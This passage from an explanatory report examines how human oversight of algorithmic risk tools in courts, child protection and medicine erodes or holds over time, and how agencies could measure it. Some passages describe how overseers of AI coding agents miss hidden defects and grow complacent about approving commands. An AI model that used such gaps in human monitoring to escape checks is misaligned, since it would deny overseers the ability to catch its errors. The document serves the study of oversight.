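People may also judge a tool's mistakes more harshly than their own. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people predicted real outcomes, such as how well business students did during and after their program. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw how they turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay in the next round.

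The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five experiments. Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when forecasting for business students and 90–97% larger when forecasting airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better overall, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. This difference was statistically clear in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

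Confidence changed in the same lopsided way. In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 on a five-point scale, on average, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.5. The human's mistakes were larger than the model's, but seeing them caused a clear drop in confidence in the human in only one of the four experiments.

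These people saw every result, good and bad, and still turned away from the better forecaster. A judge who sees mainly failures has more reason to do so. If aversion to errors explains a decline, adherence should drop soon after staff first see the tool fail. Kentucky's early decline roughly fits this pattern, but rearrests take weeks or months to happen, so aversion to errors cannot easily explain a drop in the first weeks.

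The experiments differ from a courtroom in other ways. The participants were mostly students and online workers, and they had to commit to the model or the human for the whole next round, whereas a judge can keep using the tool for some defendants while ignoring it for others.

Being able to override a tool may help keep staff from abandoning it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) describes follow-up research in which people became more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. But this freedom does not seem to be enough on its own, since Kentucky's judges could override the recommendation from the first day and still followed it less over time.

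### Does trust start high or low?

People may trust a new tool at first, then lose confidence in it when they see that it is imperfect. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, and that earlier studies of distrust had mixed results. This fits the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants had more confidence in the model than in human forecasters until they saw its results.

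*Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Glikson and Woolley, 2020), a review of earlier research, found that trust in robots tended to start low and rise with experience, while trust in virtual assistants and in AI hidden inside other software tended to start high and fall. A risk score on a court's computer is closer to the hidden kind, so based on this review we would expect trust in it to fall.

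The comparison is loose because the review draws its pattern from separate studies of different technologies, many more sophisticated than a points score. Trust also differs from adherence. A doctor may distrust a warning but follow it because ignoring it would require paperwork.

### Blame and political cover

A judge may stop following a lenient recommendation without thinking it less accurate. In Virginia, a low score seemed to protect lenient judges from blame if the person reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac call this explanation the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack ads in the 1980s.

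The tool protects its user from blame only while the public accepts it as a reasonable excuse. That protection may weaken quickly if someone with a low score commits a notorious crime. In the earlier example of Albright's formula, the recommendation lowered the expected blame for release to 1.2 units, below the 1.5 units for money bail. If newspapers then attacked the tool and the judge's blame for misconduct by the defendant rose from 6 units to 8, the expected blame for release would rise to 1.6. The judge would go back to money bail even though the defendant's risk was still 20%.

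This explanation predicts a sudden fall in adherence after bad publicity, even among judges whose own released defendants have stayed out of trouble. Angelova and colleagues' study of shocking cases comes close to testing this. They think judges overreact to recent and vivid events, but Albright points out that judges may instead expect more public scrutiny of leniency after such a case. The quick recovery fits both accounts, because memories and press attention both fade.

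Fear of blame can also strengthen adherence when the tool recommends the harsher option. Albright describes calls to remove Milwaukee's district attorney after a person on low bail committed a lethal crime, with critics objecting in part that the bail did not match the risk assessment. Someone who ignores a warning is easier to blame than someone who never received one, so staff will probably be slower to stop following harsh recommendations than lenient ones.

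### Citing the score when it helps

Judges do seem to use scores as cover for their decisions. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023. The judges tended to cite scores that supported a decision and disregard those that didn't. One admitted to sometimes using a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Another found the score most useful when there was no time to read the file. Esthappan also watched a judge order detention despite a low score because the case involved a high-capacity gun magazine.

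Many of the judges worried about releasing someone who would go on to hurt people, and judges in one county had a rule of thumb about staying out of the next day's newspaper. They described no similar pressure over people they had detained needlessly. In the hearings Esthappan observed, judges routinely announced that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions, then began some rulings with a phrase like "despite the" score.

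If judges use scores this way, adherence can fall when an election approaches or bail reform becomes a political fight, because leniency feels less safe. The routine announcement could continue unchanged. Adherence could also recover once the pressure passes, which would be less likely if judges had decided the tool predicted poorly.

Esthappan concludes that judges used scores to legitimize punishment, although in the clearest example of political cover, the score supported leniency toward a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. The interviews explain how judges use scores selectively, but they rely on judges' own accounts and cover a single year, so they do not show whether selective use increases the longer a court has a tool.

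### Why reliable tools get less scrutiny

Courts tend to learn of failed releases whether or not anyone checks the tool. With many other tools, staff find a mistake only if they look for it, so the mistakes they miss make the tool seem more accurate than it is.

Suppose a clerk receives 100 recommendations a month, of which four are wrong. The clerk carefully checks half of the 100 and finds about two mistakes, then cuts back to checking a quarter and finds about one. The tool seems to have improved, which gives the clerk a reason to check even less.

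Checking less is sometimes sensible. Someone who carefully checks 200 recommendations and finds no mistakes can be fairly confident that the tool's error rate is below about 1.5%. Checking less becomes dangerous if a software update or a new kind of case makes the tool less accurate after staff have stopped checking.

Lee and Moray (1992) studied this kind of adjustment in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, using a simulated juice-pasteurizing plant. Operators' trust in the plant fell when a fault appeared, then recovered gradually. In later work, the same researchers found that operators tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control. Similarly, most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. A person's adherence can therefore change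 because their confidence in themselves has changed, even if their opinion of the tool has not.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on how people supervise machines. People missed more of a machine's failures when other tasks competed for their attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not prevent it. In one of the experiments, people caught fewer failures when the machine's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a loop in which people check less, see nothing go wrong, and then check even less.

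More recently, testers in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. This decline took hours at most, so it doesn't show whether checking keeps weakening over months or soon settles at a low level. Repeated alerts can also dull attention, but doctors who stop reading them usually dismiss them, which lowers adherence.

Staff do not always stop checking. Allegheny's call screeners partly corrected for faulty scores for more than two years, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had to look at a family's records anyway, so they had other information to check the score against. Complacency is probably a greater risk where staff look only at the tool's output.

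### Losing the skill to disagree

People who rely on a tool for long enough may become worse at the task. They would then be less able to spot the tool's mistakes, and perhaps less confident about overriding it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the exam.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) covers doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI. It compares the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after. The main measure was the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

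*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 procedures afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that detection fell in several centers and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

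The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so the season, the mix of patients or an existing trend could explain part of the fall, as the review notes. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may have kept it but searched less hard after getting used to the software's help.

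### A trial that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The table shows the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

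| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six more experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their results without it were about the same at the end as at the beginning, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed at any stage.

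The trial makes rapid loss of skill seem less likely but does not rule it out. Some of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, close in size to the Polish one. The two studies also tested different situations, because the Norwegian doctors lost the software altogether and may have concentrated harder as a result, while the Polish centers still used it routinely.

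Neither study measured how often doctors followed the software's marks, so a link between lost skill and greater deference is still an inference. This explanation also applies poorly to simple risk scores, because a judge who hears that a defendant is "moderate" risk still listens to the lawyers and weighs the charge. Loss of skill is more plausible with newer AI systems that do most of the looking or writing.

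### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different changes, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Expected change in adherence | Likely speed | Supporting observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing only some mistakes | Falls for lenient advice, holds for harsh advice | Gradual | Judges who happen to see more rearrests drift further |
| Aversion after errors | Falls | Soon after the first visible errors | People leave the tool even after watching it beat them |
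| Loss of cover | Falls for lenient advice | Sudden, after publicity | Decisions change but private estimates of risk do not |
| Less checking | Rises | Minutes to months | People spend less time per case and accept more wrong advice |
| Loss of skill | Rises | Months or years | People do worse without the tool, even when they try hard |

Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, which would help researchers test whether judges follow a tool less after seeing it make mistakes. By chance, some judges will have more rearrests among the people they release on the tool's advice. If those judges later override the tool more than their colleagues do, their experience with its failures is the likely cause. If adherence falls among all the state's judges in the same week, publicity is the more likely cause, especially if the fall is larger among judges who face an election.

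Growing deference is harder to interpret because people should follow a tool more if they learn that it is good. Researchers would need to look separately at cases where the tool is wrong. Staff who have learned when to trust it will still reject many of its mistakes, while staff who have stopped checking will accept more of them. An agency could test whether staff have become careless or lost skill by asking them to decide some cases without the tool and giving them plenty of time. If they are as accurate as they used to be, they still have the skill but had not been using it.

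Several of these processes can affect the same person at once. Suppose a judge receives equal numbers of recommendations to release and to detain. In the first year, the judge follows 60% of the release recommendations and 80% of the detain recommendations. In the fifth year, the judge follows 50% and 90%. Overall adherence is 70% in both years, but the judge has become stricter with both groups of defendants.

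## Do early override rates predict long-run oversight?

The rate at which staff override a risk tool in its first six months is a weak guide to the rate five years later. A slow decline barely shows in the first few months, and later changes to the law, the tool or the caseload can change the rate's direction. Even a reliable forecast of the rate would not show whether staff catch the tool's mistakes, because an override can correct a mistake or introduce one. An agency can learn that only by looking at which recommendations staff override.

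### What six months of data could have shown in Kentucky

After Kentucky's 2011 law, release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points, and more than half of that gain had disappeared by January 2016. Suppose, for illustration, that exactly half disappeared over those 55 months and that the gain shrank by the same proportion each month. The number of points left after *t* months would then be

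13 × 0.5<sup>t/55</sup>

| Months after the law | Points left | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.1 | 7% |
| 12 | 11.2 | 14% |
| 24 | 9.6 | 26% |
| 55 | 6.5 | 50% |

The loss in the first six months is about 1 percentage point, which an evaluation could easily miss. Kentucky had about 12,000 cases a month, so the difference between two months' statewide rates would have a standard error of about 0.6 points from chance alone. For a single court with 500 cases a month, the standard error would be about 3 points.

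Even an evaluator who noticed the drop could not have projected it far ahead. Suppose the evaluator estimated a loss of 1 point, give or take 1. If the true loss was zero and stayed there, all 13 points would remain in January 2016. If it was 2 points and the gain kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, fewer than 3 would remain.

The actual trend was less smooth. Release without money bail began to fall almost at once, so an early evaluation might have caught more of the decline than the table suggests. It rose again in July 2013, when the state changed tools, and a projection from 2011 would not have included that rise. The figure is also not an override rate, because it covers all defendants, including high-risk ones for whom the law made no recommendation.

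In the western child protection county, the score's effect seems to have shrunk within months. If it had halved every six months, an evaluation after six months would have found half of it gone, compared with 7% in the Kentucky illustration. An evaluation of only the first few weeks would have overstated the lasting effect. Haim and Vaithianathan interpret their estimates as applying to the early months of deployment. Counting how often supervisors opened the dashboard would also have been misleading, because use rose while the effect faded.

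### Do offices and individuals keep their early rates?

No published study appears to have correlated early override rates with later ones, across offices or across staff. The nearest evidence gives little reason to expect early rates to closely match later ones. In New York City, judges in Queens followed release recommendations in violent felony cases more often than judges in Staten Island in 2021, but less often in 2023. At Zara, after the company changed the pricing tool's screen, adherence rose among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least and fell among those who had followed it most.

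A steady early rate can also shift when conditions change. UCLA's physicians responded to the depression alert at about the same rate for well over a year, then less often after the number of other alerts doubled. Anyone who evaluated the alert at the end of 2018 would have had good reason to expect the response rate to stay steady.

In Kentucky, judges' behavior before the law may have predicted their long-run behavior better than their first response to the law did. Figures from Stevenson and Doleac and from Albright suggest that many judges ended up close to the pre-law average.

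Court records from Kentucky or Virginia could support a proper test. Researchers would correlate judges' override rates in the first six months with their rates in year five, allowing for small caseloads. Suppose judges' true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each judge decides 40 eligible cases in each period. Chance would add about 8 points of noise to each judge's observed rate, so the correlation would be only about 0.8 even if no judge's true rate changed.

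Judges' early override rates could correlate highly with their later rates even if the average changed. If every judge overrode the tool 20 percentage points more often by year five, the correlation could still be perfect. Early rates would then predict which judges override the tool most, but not how often the court as a whole does.

### The same override rate can hide good or bad oversight

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and staff override 50. Staff can only follow each recommendation or make the opposite decision.

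| Recommendations that staff override | Mistakes caught | Correct recommendations rejected | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong ones | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 at random | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| 50 correct ones | 0 | 50 | 150 |

The override rate is 5% in every row. With no overrides at all, there would be 100 wrong decisions, so staff who override at random do more harm than staff who approve everything. As a formula:

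override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that staff catch, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. An agency that knows the override rate and the tool's error rate still has two unknowns, *c* and *f*, and only one equation.

The override rate limits how many of a tool's mistakes staff can catch. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, staff who override 5% of its recommendations can catch at most half its mistakes. An agency that knows how often its tool is wrong can therefore tell from a very low override rate that staff are missing many mistakes, but a higher rate doesn't prove that they are catching them.

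*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework for human oversight that treats monitoring as a signal detection task. Overseers look for cues that something is wrong and intervene once they have enough evidence. They may miss cues because the interface is poor, they have too little time, or they lack attention, motivation or training. Several of these problems can worsen after adoption, for example when caseloads grow or training sessions stop.

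It is often hard to say what counts as a mistake in a risk score. If a tool gives a defendant a 10% chance of rearrest and police do rearrest that person, the score may still have been right. Staff can catch a mistake only if they have information that reveals it, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else or a recent threat that the tool does not use. Allegheny's software fault was unusually informative because researchers could work out which scores were wrong.

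Other easy measures have the same weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. The study concludes that neither activity, confidence, nor the correctness of the final result shows on its own whether someone is really overseeing an agent. The code can be correct simply because the agent made no mistakes.

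### What a falling override rate could mean

Suppose staff override 96 of 1,000 recommendations in a tool's first year and 62 of 1,000 in its third. The table lists three possible explanations for the drop.

| | Wrong recommendations | Mistakes caught | Correct recommendations rejected | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 60 | 36 | 76 |
| Year 3, better tool | 40 | 24 | 38 | 54 |
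| Year 3, more deference | 100 | 30 | 32 | 102 |
| Year 3, better judgment | 100 | 60 | 2 | 42 |

If the developer has improved the tool, staff can be as careful as before and still override it less, because it makes fewer mistakes. If staff have grown deferential, they catch only half as many of its mistakes as before, and they now make slightly more errors than the tool would alone. In the last row, staff have learned when the tool is right, so they catch as many mistakes as in the first year but reject hardly any correct recommendations.

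The timing of a fall in override rates can help identify its cause. A sudden drop in the month when a new version arrives probably comes from the tool, while a slow drop under an unchanged version suggests a change in the staff or the cases. But a drop caused by a new version doesn't necessarily mean the tool got better. ICE's revisions brought its tool closer to what officers already did, which would reduce overrides whether or not the recommendations improved.

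Regulators tend to be suspicious when staff rarely override an algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) discusses guidance that treats routine agreement as a sign that the human role may be nominal. Routine agreement is a reasonable reason to investigate, but a target for overrides could backfire, because staff could meet it by overriding a few harmless recommendations each month. If an agency's staff met a 5% quota by overriding recommendations at random, the agency would make 140 wrong decisions instead of 100, as shown in the middle row of the earlier table.

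### Monitoring that would answer the question

The easiest improvement is to break down override rates by staff cohort and time since adoption, which helps separate changes in staff habits from the effects of turnover. An agency can do this with ordinary records if they show who made each decision, when that person started and which version of the tool was in use. However, the groups can be very small, as they were in Allegheny. The breakdown also cannot fully separate the effects of experience, hiring date and calendar year, because the year someone was hired plus their years in the job always equals the calendar year. Nor does it measure whether staff are right to override the tool.

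Researchers could repeat the comparison around a score cutoff each year to see whether the recommendation still changes borderline decisions. This takes no staff time but requires many cases. Suppose judges release about 40% of defendants near the cutoff, and the gap in release rates between the two sides shrinks from 12 percentage points to 6. Researchers would need roughly 2,000 cases on each side in each of the two years to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, and more if they also adjusted for the slope of the score. A state might have that many, but most counties would not. The method also leaves out cases far from the cutoff and cannot show whether the changed decisions were better.

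Test cases with known errors directly measure how often staff catch errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers' training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. An agency could use similar cases as a yearly test, mixed with correct recommendations so that staff could not score well by rejecting everything. With 200 wrong recommendations a year and a catch rate of around 60%, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. At 15 minutes each, the wrong recommendations alone would take 50 hours to review, or 200 staff hours if teams of four discussed them together.

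A child protection agency that tests staff with deliberately false scores cannot ethically let those scores decide what happens to a real child, so it would have to use old or invented files, or stop each decision before it took effect. Staff who recognize a test will probably look harder than usual. Tests also cover only the errors their designers thought of, and the most dangerous errors may be ones nobody expected. Frequent tests could make staff more alert in their ordinary work, since people supervising machines catch more failures when reliability varies. That would improve oversight, but the results would no longer show how staff behave without tests.

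An agency could also ask staff to record a decision in some cases before they see the score. It could then compare the first and final decisions to calculate the reliance measure γ, which it cannot calculate from an ordinary override rate. If the first decisions become less accurate over the years, staff may be losing the skill to judge cases unaided.

Small samples are also a problem here. In an office with 2,000 cases a year, a random 5% sample would contain 100 cases. If staff initially disagreed with the tool in 30 of them, the margin of error for γ could be as wide as 18 percentage points either way. To narrow that margin, the agency would have to combine several years of data or ask for first decisions more often, which takes more time.

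Green discusses this procedure as a way to make people think for themselves, so it may change the behavior it is supposed to measure. Writing down an answer may make people less willing to give it up. Staff who have absorbed the tool's logic will also tend to agree with it before they see the score. Their γ does not measure that earlier influence, which researchers could detect only by comparing these staff with people who had never used the tool.

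These designs work best together. For example, yearly cutoff comparisons could show that a recommendation no longer changes decisions. First decisions could then help show whether staff now ignore it or already agree with it, and test cases could show whether they still notice when it is wrong.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overseers must know they may override the system, and that doing so should not hurt their careers when managers measure how many cases they process. If an override takes ten extra minutes and managers rank staff by cases closed, a low override rate may reflect the ranking more than their trust in the tool.

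### What the EU AI Act requires over time

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many tools for policing, courts and public benefits, although a simple points checklist may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Three articles bear on oversight after launch:

- Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.
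- Article 26 requires organizations that use a system to monitor its operation and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still complies.

The Act therefore treats oversight as a continuing duty. But it sets no acceptable override rate, and these articles do not prescribe a test of whether overseers catch mistakes. An organization could train its staff, give them authority, and monitor the system for technical faults without finding out that staff had stopped reading the files.

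Article 26 also requires organizations to keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. In the Kentucky illustration, about 1 point of a 6.5-point decline would occur in the first six months. An agency that kept its logs for only six months could not compare later decisions with those made just after adoption, unless it had saved the figures elsewhere.

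The main high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 26, now apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including the policing, court and benefits tools. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. It will be years before anyone can study how oversight changes under these rules.

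### Can people do what oversight rules ask?

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his reading of the evidence, people struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Oversight rules can then make a faulty tool seem safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility because a person signed off on the decision.

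Some evidence from courts and medicine supports him. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse by overriding the tool than they would have by following it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Working conditions make the task harder. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green's observation that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review.

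*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts much of this criticism but describes the research as mixed. In some tasks, for example, decisions are more accurate when people choose from a limited set of answers that the system proposes. The paper argues that oversight can work if overseers have enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own behavior, and intentions that fit the role. On this view, oversight may fail because agencies put people in an impossible position, rather than because people cannot do the job.

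Allegheny's call screeners partly corrected for faulty scores, though they may still have missed many cases. Green's claim that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect is therefore too sweeping as a general rule, but it is a reasonable default where nobody has tested whether they can.

People on both sides want evidence, and they differ mainly in how hopeful they are about the result. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and to submit that case to public review. This would shift the burden of proof from critics to the agency. But it could delay useful tools while existing human decisions, which may be worse, escape the same scrutiny.

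Testing before adoption can show that well-trained staff catch mistakes while the tool is new to them, but not that their successors will do so in year five with heavier caseloads and less training. Green therefore calls for monitoring to continue after adoption, and cites the change in Kentucky judges' behavior as a reason.
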